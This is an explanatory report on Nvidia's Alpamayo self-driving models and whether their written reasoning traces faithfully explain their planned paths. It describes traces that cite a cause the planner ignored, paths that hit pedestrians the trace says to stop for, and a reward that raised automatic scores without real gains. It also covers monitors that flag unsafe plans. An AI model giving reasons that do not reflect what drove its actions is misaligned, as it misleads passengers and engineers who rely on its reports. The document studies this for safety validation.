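In output supervision, engineers run the teacher on recorded clips, save the paths and traces it produces, and train the student to reproduce them. Nvidia's *What Are The Best Tools For Using A Large Reasoning AV Model* (2026) describes using Alpamayo 1.5 as a teacher that writes traces in a data centre for smaller models to learn from. The student can also learn the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a 60 per cent chance to waiting behind a parked van and 40 per cent to going round it, the student learns that both are reasonable, which it wouldn't learn from a single recorded path.

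In feature supervision, the student learns to match the numbers inside the teacher. A typical loss is:

loss = (converted student features − teacher features)²

The conversion is needed because the student's lists of numbers are usually shorter than the teacher's. Suppose one of the teacher's numbers is 0.9 when there are cones at the edge of the road and 0.1 when there aren't. If the student's converted number is 0.4 in a scene with cones, that adds 0.25 to the loss. (Real features are rarely this tidy.)

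Neither method requires the student to write anything. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions DiMA, a method from other researchers in which a model that uses language trains a planner that has no language model.

In the construction clip, the teacher plans a nudge to the left and writes that the cones are the reason. If this is true, the teacher would have driven straight on without the cones. Engineers could then train a student on the teacher's paths alone. If most of the training clips with cones also had a car ahead that had moved left, the student could learn to copy that car. The student's path in this clip would be almost the same as the teacher's, but the teacher's sentence would be a false explanation of it. If the student met the same cones on an empty road, it might drive into them.

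If the engineers train the student on the sentences as well, it has to recognise cones well enough to mention them, but it could still base its path on the car ahead. The student would then write the same sentence and plan the same path as the teacher, but the sentence would faithfully explain only the teacher's path. A student could also learn to steer by the cones from a teacher that didn't. Feature supervision should make the shortcut of relying on the car ahead less likely, because it trains the student to represent the cones, but the part that plans the path could still ignore them.

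### What the 99-millisecond test measured

Nvidia's researchers tested an early Alpamayo model in a real car. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the car drove through city traffic without human intervention, and illustrates one junction, where it stopped at a red light and turned when the light went green. The paper doesn't give the distance or number of drives, so the test is evidence that the model can drive a car, but not of how reliably.

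The paper's abstract connects these road tests with a latency of 99 milliseconds between receiving the images and producing a path. The researchers measured this on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, not on one of Nvidia's car computers. Writing the 40-token trace took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, so a model that skipped it needed only 29.

The researchers give 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for driving. Each token of the trace took 1.75 milliseconds, so a 41-token trace, together with the rest of the model's processing, would have exceeded that limit.

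The researchers don't give the size of the model they timed, but it was probably not the 10-billion-parameter model that Nvidia later released, at least not in its ordinary form. A language model normally reads all its parameters from memory for every token. A backbone of 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each would have to read 16 gigabytes every 1.75 milliseconds, roughly five times as fast as this card's memory can supply them. The researchers must have timed a smaller model, compressed a larger one, or used a method that produces several tokens at once.

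As one possible improvement, the paper suggested "reasoning on demand", in which a model would write a trace only in dangerous or ambiguous situations.

### Alpamayo 2 Edge

A car running Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Edge would produce explanations on the road, but not all the time. In its post of 10 November, Nvidia describes the model as designed for real-time use on DRIVE AGX Thor. It produces paths and Chain of Causation traces, but generates the traces "only when needed".

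Nvidia built the Edge model on the small reasoning model in Cosmos 3 Edge, not by cutting down Alpamayo 2 Super. According to *英伟达博客发声*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), Nvidia used Alpamayo 2 Super to label recorded driving with causes and then trained the Edge model on those labels. This is an unusual kind of output supervision, because the Edge model seems to have learned its explanations from a larger model's account of what human drivers did, not from that model's reasons for its own plans.

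When the Edge model classifies a scene as routine, it outputs a special marker instead of a trace and plans the path directly. The model learns to make this choice from its training data, in which the labels are concentrated at moments when a car changes what it is doing. Leiphone notes that the published design has no separate risk detector for this. On a quiet motorway, the car might produce no traces for many minutes.

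Skipping the trace in routine scenes saves time, but an engineer who finds no trace can't tell whether the scene was routine or the model missed something. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian at the kerb, for example, it will class the scene as routine and probably write nothing. A useful experiment would force the model to write traces in scenes it classes as routine. If its paths stayed the same, that would suggest that it can safely skip the traces there.

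In one respect, the Edge model is better placed than Alpamayo 1 to give correct reasons, because its video goes back further. Alpamayo 1 received 0.4 seconds of video, which left out some of the causes that labellers could cite. The Edge model receives 22 images from six cameras, and those from its two front cameras go back two seconds. A pedestrian who stepped behind a van a second ago may still appear in one of the images, so the model's explanation is less likely to be a guess.

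According to an AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's post, the delay from image to path on Thor is 160 to 190 milliseconds. That is well above the usual limit of 100 milliseconds given in the 2025 paper. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 1.6 to 1.9 metres in that time. The summary doesn't specify whether this delay includes writing a trace.

Nvidia reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the model's driving by 48.9 per cent over the best version without it. Leiphone gives a score of 15.15 kilometres between at-fault accidents or departures from the road, measured in 875 simulated scenes, each run three times. If the 48.9 per cent refers to this score, the best version without the training scored about 10.2 kilometres.

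The teacher, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored only 1.50, about a tenth of its student's score, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The teacher's comes from a different set of 913 scenes and may include encounters that were not the car's fault. Leaving those out roughly doubled the scores in Nvidia's 2025 test, so it would explain only part of the tenfold gap. The 48.9 per cent measures the effect of reinforcement learning, not of the traces.

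### A judge for the small model's reasons

To keep the smaller model's reasoning from getting worse, Nvidia used AlpaJudge, a separate model it had calibrated against human judgments, to select training examples and supply rewards. Leiphone describes two versions. One compares a trace with a reference explanation and receives no images. The other has no reference and receives the trace, images from the front cameras, and the meta-actions the car took before and after. Sixty per cent of the score it gives depends on whether the action in the trace is safe and matches what the car did. The rest depends on whether the causes in the trace are visible in the scene, complete and logically connected to the action.

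Nvidia compared AlpaJudge with an older reward while training a model based on Alpamayo 2 Super:

| Reward | Gain in automatic score | Gain in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Older reward | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| AlpaJudge | 10.2% | 11.4% |

The older reward improved the traces' automatic scores, but human ratings showed almost none of that gain. This is another reason to be careful with the 2025 paper's 45 per cent gain in reasoning quality, which also came from an automatic score.

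AlpaJudge's gain held up with human raters. But the raters, like AlpaJudge, could assess only whether a trace matched the scene and the car's movement. The student that copies the car ahead but gives the cones as its reason would do well with both.

### What the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs

The CLA runs DRIVE AV, Nvidia's own driving software. Nvidia describes it as a level 2 system, which means it steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises and remains responsible. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, "alongside a parallel classical safety stack". Nvidia doesn't mention Alpamayo on its page about the software.

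Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post rode in a CLA in San Francisco with Ali Kani, the head of Nvidia's automotive business. Her article calls the end-to-end half of the system Alpamayo, but explains that the public Alpamayo models are teachers, not the software in the car. Nvidia told her that the network in the car takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory. She writes that people might one day ask such a car questions like "Why did you stop?", but that the current CLA isn't designed for this.

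Mercedes-Benz's page *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* describes how the driver turns the system on with a steering-wheel button and how it changes lanes, turns at junctions and handles traffic lights. The page mentions no spoken or written explanations, so the best available evidence suggests that a CLA driver neither sees nor hears a reason for what the car does.

A software update seems unlikely to change this soon. Se reports that the car uses Nvidia's Orin chip, but Nvidia designed Alpamayo 2 Edge for Thor, the next generation. Mercedes-Benz says the car's computer performs 254 trillion operations per second, while Nvidia lists up to 2,000 trillion for Thor. The real gap is smaller because Thor's figure is for simpler 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz plan a self-driving S-Class on a newer design with two Thor computers. That car would have more computing power to run a model that writes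 out its reasoning.

American drivers can't use the CLA system yet. In January, Nvidia expected it on US roads by the end of 2026, but Mercedes-Benz's page, updated in November, lists the first half of 2027 for both the United States and Germany. The later date fits the fact sheet, in which Nvidia expected the first production cars with models distilled from Alpamayo around late 2026 or early 2027. Chinese customers already have a version, but Mercedes-Benz developed it with Momenta, a Chinese company.

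### When a rule overrides the network

The classical safety stack is more conventional software that runs beside the network and enforces explicit limits. Nvidia describes it as a backup for sensing, planning and carrying out the plan. In Kani's example, a sign at a junction forbids turning right on red. The network might find a gap in traffic and plan the turn, but the classical stack would block it.

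This matters for explanations because the car's behaviour then has two sources. Suppose a future CLA had a network that wrote traces, and at this junction it wrote "turn right because the gap is clear". That could be a faithful account of the network's plan, yet the car would be standing still because of the rule.

A faithful explanation would be easy to produce for the safety stack's decisions. Engineers wrote its rules, so the software can record which one applied and when, and the car could display "no right turn on red" without a language model. If the safety stack misread the sign, the record would still show why the car stopped. A car that combined Alpamayo with the safety stack would have to track which one was controlling it at each moment and take its explanation from that one.

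### Whose plan is being explained?

When Alpamayo 1.5 writes a trace and then plans a path, the trace is an explanation of the model's own plan. The trace is faithful if the cause it names influenced that path. Researchers can test this directly on the model by changing the traces and erasing objects from the images, as the KAIST group did.

A student model that imitates a teacher's explanations, such as Alpamayo 2 Edge, also attaches its sentences to its own plans, so the same standard applies. A close match with the teacher's wording shows only that the student learned the wording. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 can't be assumed to hold for the Edge model, which has a different backbone, different training and about a quarter of the parameters. Se lists as an open question how much of a teacher's behaviour survives distillation. Researchers could repeat the KAIST edits on the Edge model.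 They should use the compressed version that runs in the car, since compression can also change a model's behaviour.

Nvidia also proposes that developers use the paths and traces of Alpamayo 2 Super, the teacher, to evaluate the smaller student models in cars. If the teacher plans its own path through a recorded clip and explains it, the trace describes what the teacher would do, rather than why the student drove as it did. "Nudge left for the cones" can then be a faithful explanation of the teacher's path even if the student hit the cones.

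The teacher could instead receive the student's path and explain why the student took it, much as it labels human driving. Like the friend in the passenger seat, it would be explaining another driver's decision. Its explanation is faithful only if the cause it names influenced the student. To test that, the student has to drive the scene with the cones erased, because rerunning the teacher would test the wrong network.

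A company could use this method to produce explanations for a car whose own network generates none, like the CLA's. A driver who later read "the car moved left to give the cones more room" couldn't tell that a different network had generated the sentence in a data centre. But an explanation written afterwards doesn't have to be ready in a tenth of a second, so the company would have time to test possible causes. It could rerun the car's network with the cones erased, then with the car ahead erased, and name only a cause whose removal changed the path.

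## Can engineers use the traces to find faults and argue that a car is safe?

Suppose a test car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a woman steps into its lane 20 metres ahead and stands still. The car can stop in time by slowing at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but not an emergency stop. Afterwards an engineer examines the trace and the planned path that Alpamayo produced at that moment. Nvidia claims that having both makes it easier to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or path generation.

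This kind of diagnosis assumes that each step feeds the next. But Alpamayo's planner can also work directly from the images, and the KAIST edits showed that it often plans much the same path without the trace. So a step can look sound in the text even if the planner made little use of it.

| Trace | Path | What this suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions her | Drives on | The fault is in generating the path | Push the planner towards a stop and see whether it can produce one |
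| Doesn't mention her | Drives on | The model didn't detect her | Look for her in the model's internal features |
| Doesn't mention her | Stops | The trace left her out, or the car stopped for something else | Erase her from the images and plan again |
| Mentions her | Stops | Nothing went wrong | Erase her, and also change the car's past motion |

### When the trace mentions her and the car drives on

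*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) found that this usually happens when a pedestrian appears close in front of Alpamayo. The researchers took 1,045 real scenes from Nvidia's public dataset and inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car. Each object stood or arrived at a point that the car would reach in half a second to two seconds. They then compared the model's plans for the edited and original scenes, using the same random numbers for both.

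When researchers inserted a pedestrian, the traces of Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super nearly always changed to describe slowing or stopping for the pedestrian, but most of the planned paths still hit her. Alpamayo 1.5 did best with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, though 62 per cent of its plans were still unsafe. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of plans without an at-fault collision when the models could see an object two seconds away.

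| Inserted object | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Standing pedestrian | 35.7 | 15.9 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 35.1 | 34.1 |
| Stationary car | 25.7 | 25.2 |

The inserted objects weren't fully photorealistic, but an ordinary object detector found 99.3 per cent of them, and the pedestrians appeared in the traces. Poor rendering therefore probably explains little of the failure. However, the test scored single plans, and a car that replans many times a second might brake harder a moment later.

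In these scenes the trace is useful to an engineer because it suggests that she shouldn't spend time retraining the model to recognise pedestrians. But "action generation" still covers two faults that need different repairs. The planner may be unable to brake hard, or it may be able to but respond too weakly to the evidence that it should.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found a way to tell these apart. (Nvidia's Marco Pavone is again one of them.) They left Alpamayo 1.5's network unchanged and added a term to the update that turns random numbers into a path:

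new draft = old draft + 0.1 × v(old draft, scene, reason) − η × slope of penalty

The penalty grows roughly with the square of how far the draft overshoots a safe stopping point, and η sets how strongly the penalty changes the draft. If the safe point is 15 metres ahead and the draft reaches 20 metres, each update moves the draft back towards the safe point. The researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position, so this was a test of the planner rather than a repair a car could use.

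In simulated streets with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1 per cent of the model's normal paths hit the obstacle. With the added push, 14.5 per cent did, all in scenes where the obstacle was only 8 metres away. The model also drove through 24 reconstructions of real streets in which it had to brake for a stopped car. It hit the car in 13 of them without the push and in none with it. The planner could evidently brake, so the main fault was that the evidence of an obstacle had too little influence on the path.

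A trace could not have revealed this, because it would read "stop for the pedestrian" whether the planner was unable to brake or merely unresponsive. Engineers can also locate such a fault without a trace. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained part of another driving model, ReCogDrive, which writes no reasons. They changed only the part that generates its path, using edited scenes with paths that braked, and left the part that interprets the images as it was. The gain in safe plans when an object appeared rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, so the part that interprets the images must already have supplied most of what the planner needed.

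The traces can also help engineers find faults in how the models handle stationary cars. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases and Alpamayo 2 Super in 24 per cent. The most common instruction in Alpamayo 1.5's traces was to keep a distance from the car, as if it were moving. An engineer could reasonably suspect that the models had learned to treat cars ahead as moving, and could look for more examples of stopped cars to train on. But correcting the wording of the traces wouldn't be enough, because most of the plans still ended in a collision when Theodoridis and colleagues explicitly told the models to stop immediately.

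### When the trace leaves her out

If the trace doesn't mention the woman and the car drives on, the model may still have detected her but not treated her as relevant. That is closer to a fault in reasoning than to the detection failure an engineer would naturally infer.

Cercola and colleagues trained a decoder, a small classifier that reads a network's internal features, on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for an obstacle. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the decoder picked out the one with the obstacle 99.8 per cent of the time. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model planned paths that ran into it.

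In another set of scenes with hazards, the traces called for slowing or stopping in 55 per cent of cases. Together with a detector that used the model's visual features, they flagged 87 per cent. So in about a third of these scenes, the features gave some sign of the hazard but the trace did not call for caution. Some of these detections may have been luck, since the detector also raised an alarm in 11 per cent of ordinary scenes. Still, a trace that omits the woman is weak evidence that the model failed to detect her.

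If a decoder finds the woman, the engineer should look at what happens after perception. If it doesn't, the engineer should first check that the woman appears in the images the model received, because a pillar or a parked van may have hidden her from every camera. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that a successful decoder shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

The trace may also omit the pedestrian when the car stops. In simulated scenes with a pedestrian in the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, *VLADriveBench* found that about a quarter of Alpamayo 1.5's traces omitted the pedestrian. In the separate Uber tests described earlier, the car stopped for a pedestrian in the lane every time it used its own traces. So either the model responds to pedestrians it doesn't mention, or it mentions them at one moment and not the next. Reading the traces from several seconds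 of driving would help show which.

To find out what caused the stop, the engineer has to erase the woman from the images and run the planner again. If the new path doesn't include a stop, the model was responding to her and the explanation was incomplete. If it still does, the engineer should look for another cause, such as a red light. Leaving the woman out of the explanation could then be correct, since an explanation in Nvidia's format is meant to include only the factors that decided the manoeuvre.

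### When everything looks right

Engineers wouldn't normally investigate a case where the trace mentions the woman and the path stops. But the car may have stopped for a reason that won't be there next time. For example, it may already have been slowing for a junction, and the planner continued that motion.

This is a serious possibility for Alpamayo 1.5. Cercola and colleagues removed different inputs from 120 real clips and measured how far the path moved along the road. Removing the car's past motion had about ten times the effect of blanking the cameras. The engineer should therefore rerun the successful stop twice, once with the woman erased and the past motion kept, and once with the woman kept and the record of slowing down replaced by one of constant speed. If the path in the second test goes through her, the first stop was no evidence that the car can stop for pedestrians.

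The second replacement has to be plausible. If the images show the car approaching the street more slowly while the recorded speed stays constant, the inputs contradict each other, and a strange plan might reveal little about normal driving. Re-rendering the whole approach in a simulator avoids the contradiction but takes more work.

### Mismatches as a way to choose what to review

An engineering team can't run these tests on every moment of every drive, but traces can help it decide which moments to examine. *Drive the Thoughts*, the study of 150 trace-path pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, had people judge whether each trace was reliable and whether each path was safe.

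Fifty of the traces, a third of the total, failed the first check. Of these, 43 gave a reason that the scene didn't support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Annotators accepted 61 of 75 traces about keeping to the lane but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes, which requires the model to judge gaps and lane layout.

Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to look more closely, even though most mismatched paths were safe.

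The researchers also built automatic monitors. In the best one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 checked each plan using the trace, the path and the path's position relative to the lanes on a map. Across 100 plans, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe ones and raised 18 false alarms. A simple monitor that ignored the traces and looked for other road users within two seconds' reach flagged four of the nine and raised 33 false alarms. The traces therefore provided information that the simpler monitor lacked.

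For an engineer reviewing recordings, reading 25 plans to find seven unsafe ones is worth the effort. The same monitor would be harder to use in a moving car, because it flagged about one safe plan in five and braking at every alarm would be dangerous. It also flagged only seven of 15 unsafe plans in a separate set from hazardous scenes. People had already removed the unreliable traces from both sets, which a car would have to do automatically. The researchers chose the 150 pairs for variety, so the rates in everyday driving could be very different.

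None of this requires the trace to be faithful. A mismatch between the words and the path is worth examining even if the words had no effect on the path, just as it is worth checking two thermometers that disagree.

### Searching, labelling and grading

Several other uses that Nvidia proposes need only a correct description of the scene. An engineer who finds that the car hits standing pedestrians will want more examples, and the fleet may have recorded millions of clips. If each clip has a trace, she can search for "stop for pedestrian in lane". The search works as long as there was a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian didn't cause the model's path.

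Nvidia's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* tests search of this kind, though systems don't have to use Alpamayo's traces. It has about 2,000 plain-language queries and more than 600 videos. The main score is R-precision. If five videos are relevant to a query, R-precision is the share of those five that appear in the first five results, so a system that puts four of them there scores 0.8. Errors in the traces would lower the score of a system that searches them. They would also make the engineer's search miss the clips she most needs, those in which the model failed to mention the pedestrian, and she would be less likely to notice this.

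When labelling, a reviewer can use the boxes that Alpamayo 2 Super draws to see which pedestrian a trace refers to. Nvidia scores the boxes by dividing the area that the model's box and the correct box share by the total area they cover. Alpamayo 2 Super averaged 0.71 on an internal test, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL 32B. A box makes a trace much easier to check against the image, but it doesn't show whether the object influenced the path.

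Nvidia also suggests using the large model's paths and traces to grade smaller models. The large model's answers must be good for this to work, but its traces don't have to explain its decisions faithfully. If Alpamayo 2 Super plans to drive through a standing pedestrian, a small model that brakes for her will be further from the planned path and may get a worse grade. Engineers should therefore check the large model's plans for collisions before grading other models against them.

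### What the reasoning benchmark scores

Nvidia calls its reasoning benchmark for rare scenes "out-of-distribution", meaning the scenes are unlike most of the training data. In August, Nvidia listed Alpamayo 1.5 at 0.414 on this benchmark, behind Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433 and GPT-5.5 at 0.502.

In the public challenge based on the benchmark, entrants submit up to six explanations for each event, and the ranking uses the first. AlpaJudge scores that explanation by estimating the probability that it matches the hidden label. The final score is the average over all events, with missing events counted as zero. A final score of 0.433 could come from many partial matches or from a mixture of very good and very bad ones, so it doesn't mean that 43.3 per cent of the explanations were correct.

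The two Alpamayo models' scores differ by only 0.019, and Nvidia gives no error range. The test had 284 events in August. If scores for single events typically vary by about 0.3 around the average, chance alone would make each model's average uncertain by about 0.018, nearly as much as that difference. GPT-5.5's lead of 0.069 is harder to attribute to chance. Nvidia removed 24 events in October, so new entries aren't strictly comparable with the August scores.

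Entrants don't submit a path, so the benchmark can't detect a planner that ignores a good explanation. Alpamayo 2 Super has a slightly higher reasoning score than Alpamayo 1.5, but it reacted less to the pedestrian in the edited scenes where she was standing. The models recognised that she was standing in the lane at similar rates, 60 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5 and 56 per cent for Alpamayo 2 Super. But by the end of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 had slowed by an average of 13.0 kilometres per hour relative to its original plan, and Alpamayo 2 Super by only 7.7.

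The benchmark is still useful for choosing a model to label data or answer questions about a scene. GPT-5.5's lead suggests that a general model may be better for some of that work.

### Halos and its inspection lab

Nvidia makes the larger claim that the traces contribute to safety validation. Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) describes Halos as a safety system that covers hardware, software, tools and models "from cloud to car". According to the post on Alpamayo 2 Super, the traces feed into Halos validation "by enabling introspection into the model's understanding of the scene".

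Neither that post nor the August fact sheet describes the steps. A usable procedure would specify which traces engineers examine, how they decide whether a trace is right, and what they do when it is wrong. As of early December 2026, Nvidia does not appear to have published such a procedure or an example of a fault that Halos found through a trace. The claim may describe real internal work, but outsiders have no results to judge it by.

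Halos includes an inspection lab accredited by ANAB, the accreditation board of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) reports that the lab meets ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The lab inspects products that other companies develop with Halos, and ANSI describes these inspections as a foundation for later certification. Nvidia's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* says the lab's reports can serve as supporting evidence when a company seeks certification or approval for a vehicle.

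The lab checks conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 "by review of documentation", according to its accreditation document (ANAB, 2025). A company could include traces in that documentation. The accreditation is evidence that the lab is competent to carry out inspections, but it doesn't establish that a trace is good evidence about a car.

### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim in the safety case for the car in the example might be that, on dry city streets at up to 40 kilometres per hour, the car stops for a pedestrian in its lane whenever it has room to. The company then has to justify this claim.

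Among the standards that shape the safety argument, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. Dangers that arise without a malfunction, because of limits in perception, decision-making or specification, fall under ISO 21448, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains. If an Alpamayo model's trace mentions a pedestrian but its planned path runs through her, ISO 21448 applies, because every part of the system is working as built. The standard requires the company to gather evidence from testing and analysis that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026).

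ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a process for AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which a company should derive its AI system's safety requirements, including the car's functional requirements, a definition of the inputs the AI may receive, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for artificial edge cases that expose gaps in the data and the model. Scenes with an inserted pedestrian are an example.

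But ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't prescribe how a company should meet these objectives. Nvidia can therefore correctly say that traces "support" the specification's requirements, but so would any record that helps engineers find weaknesses. Using traces isn't enough to meet the specification. The specification may also need more work for models like Alpamayo. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles and describes the available solutions under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as incomplete. It focuses on delays in the models' output and on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour fits what people want.

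UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, which must set out explicit claims, arguments and evidence. The company is free to choose its technology and tests. It could cite traces in its safety case, but it would have to justify each inference it drew from them. A reviewer who had read the results above would reject the argument that the car will stop for a pedestrian because the trace mentions her.

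The claim about stopping needs many driving results to support it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters, the company needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A car that failed once in every 1,000 encounters would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. Even if a model passed all 1,045 scenes in the edited Nvidia dataset, the result would only support a failure rate below about one in 350. Attaching a trace to each test doesn't reduce the number required unless someone has shown that traces reliably predict failures.

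### What vehicle rules ask for

Regulators have focused on what an automated car does and who was in control, rather than on written reasons. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, one of the rules in the Halos lab's scope, requires the car to record events such as the system switching on or off, requests for the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. These records help investigators work out whether the person or the system was driving.

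A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was scheduled for a vote in June 2026. As drafted, it would require manufacturers to have a safety case, a safety management system and test results, and to monitor and report on the cars once they are in use. A company could submit traces as part of its evidence, but the draft focuses on the car's performance.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and driving software needs no general federal approval before sale. A 2021 order from the federal road safety regulator, amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. These reports cover the circumstances of the crash but not the model's reasoning.

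Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard by comparison with careful and competent human drivers. It also lets the government require companies to collect and share information. Secondary legislation sets the detailed rules, which could in principle cover traces. The government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

If a car hit someone, a stored trace would record what the model wrote just before the crash. An investigator could start there to find out why the car didn't stop, but she would also need the images, the car's past motion, the random numbers the model used and the exact version of the network. With those, she could reproduce the plan, then remove possible causes one at a time to see whether the plan changed. If the company had stored only the trace and the path, she couldn't check the explanation this way.

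### What a trace can count as evidence for

The value of a trace in a safety case depends on the claim it is meant to support.

| Claim | What a trace contributes | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We searched our recordings for rare scenes" | Good evidence, if people check a sample | A search for scenes that the traces missed |
| "The model recognised the pedestrian" | Some evidence | A check against the images, and a run with her erased |
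| "The plan carries out the stated manoeuvre" | One half of the comparison | A direct check of the path against the lane and the road |
| "The car braked because of the pedestrian" | A hypothesis to test | Runs with her erased and with different past motion |
| "The car stops for pedestrians in time" | Very little | Closed-loop and road tests |
| "The remaining risk is acceptable" | Very little | Failure rates, and how often the car meets each danger |

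Traces are better at undermining safety claims than at establishing them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes Assurance 2.0, an approach in which a safety case also records "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt its claims, and the company must answer them. If a trace reads "stop for the pedestrian" but the path drives through her, the two together are a strong defeater for the claim that the car stops for pedestrians. This is true even if the trace is not faithful, because the path alone shows the danger and the trace makes it unlikely that the model failed to detect her.

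A correct trace next to a safe path is much weaker evidence that the car is safe. The company would expect to see that pair whether the car had stopped for the pedestrian or had already been slowing for the junction. To use the pair to support its claim, the company has to run a scene in which the car would stop only if it were responding to the pedestrian, with the same woman in the same lane, no junction ahead and the car at full speed.

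## Do explanations lead passengers to trust a car the right amount?

An engineer who doubts an explanation can erase the pedestrian it mentions from the images and run the planner again, but passengers can only compare it with what they see through the windscreen and whether they feel the car brake. Nvidia expects explanations to increase passengers' trust, but that helps passengers only if the car drives well enough to justify it.

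*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) defines trust calibration as the alignment of a person's trust with what the car can do. If a car drives well on motorways but badly at roundabouts, a driver with well-calibrated trust relaxes on the motorway and keeps a foot near the brake at roundabouts. Explanations that make her relax in both places increase her trust but put her in greater danger, so she is safer with explanations that make her more nervous at roundabouts, even though she trusts the car less.

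To measure this, researchers need to compare how often passengers rely on the car when it is about to drive well with how often they rely on it when it is about to drive badly. Useful explanations widen the gap between those rates. If an explanation raises both rates equally, it persuades passengers to rely on the car more without helping them tell when they should.

Many studies ask a simpler question, whether explanations make passengers trust the car more. In a survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed they would trust an automated car significantly more if it could explain its actions, and 21 felt uneasy when they couldn't understand its behaviour. One participant gave "the car turned left to avoid colliding with a parked car" as an example of a helpful explanation. Alpamayo writes sentences much like this one, and such a sentence would presumably have reassured the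 participant just as much if the car had turned left for some other reason.

People adjust their trust when they can see a system's mistakes. In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put 36 people in a driving simulator with a system that warned them of imminent crashes at a roundabout. Trust rose over time in the group whose warnings had small timing errors and fell in the group whose warnings had larger ones. But the study tested warnings, not explanations, and a driver can notice a badly timed warning by watching the other car. If a car brakes correctly but gives a false, believable reason, the driver sees no sign of the error.

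### Good driving with a wrong reason

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a car drives well but its explanation is visibly wrong. They showed 232 people in the United States online clips of simulated rides, each 10 to 30 seconds long. The scenes included a pedestrian stepping into the road, a night-time construction zone and a flat tyre at high speed. As the car acted, an explanation appeared on its dashboard and a synthetic voice read it aloud.

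Each person watched nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation. The car drove lawfully in all of them. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version named a cyclist instead of the pedestrian, and the third also described the car as merging right. The table gives average ratings out of 10 and the share of ratings in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control themselves.

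| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Preferred to rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

When only the reason in an explanation was wrong, viewers' confidence in the car's driving fell by about a point and a half, even though they had just watched it drive well. This surprised the researchers. Confidence fell further when the explanation described the wrong action, especially if that action would have made the car crash.

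Whether the viewers were unreasonable depends on how the car produces its explanation. If the same process produces the driving and the explanation, a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist has probably misidentified her, which could matter the next time. If the car learned to explain and to drive separately, the mistake is much weaker evidence about its driving. Likewise, a correct explanation should greatly raise a passenger's confidence only if it is connected to the driving. Passengers seem to assume this connection, but the KAIST edits showed that it is weak in Alpamayo.

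The study also doesn't show how people respond to unfaithful explanations that look right. Suppose the car had braked only because the vehicle in front braked, but the voice said it was braking for a pedestrian who really was crossing. Viewers would have seen the pedestrian and had no reason to rate this explanation lower than the accurate one. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that manufacturers need accurate explanations, but a manufacturer could get the same ratings with merely plausible ones.

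Everyone saw all three versions of a scene, which probably made the errors stand out more than they would on a real journey. There was also no version without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that accurate explanations raise trust compared with giving none. Even with accurate explanations, people preferred to take control in 63 per cent of ratings. Since the car always drove well, they arguably trusted it too little, and the wrong explanations made this worse.

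### When people can't check the answer

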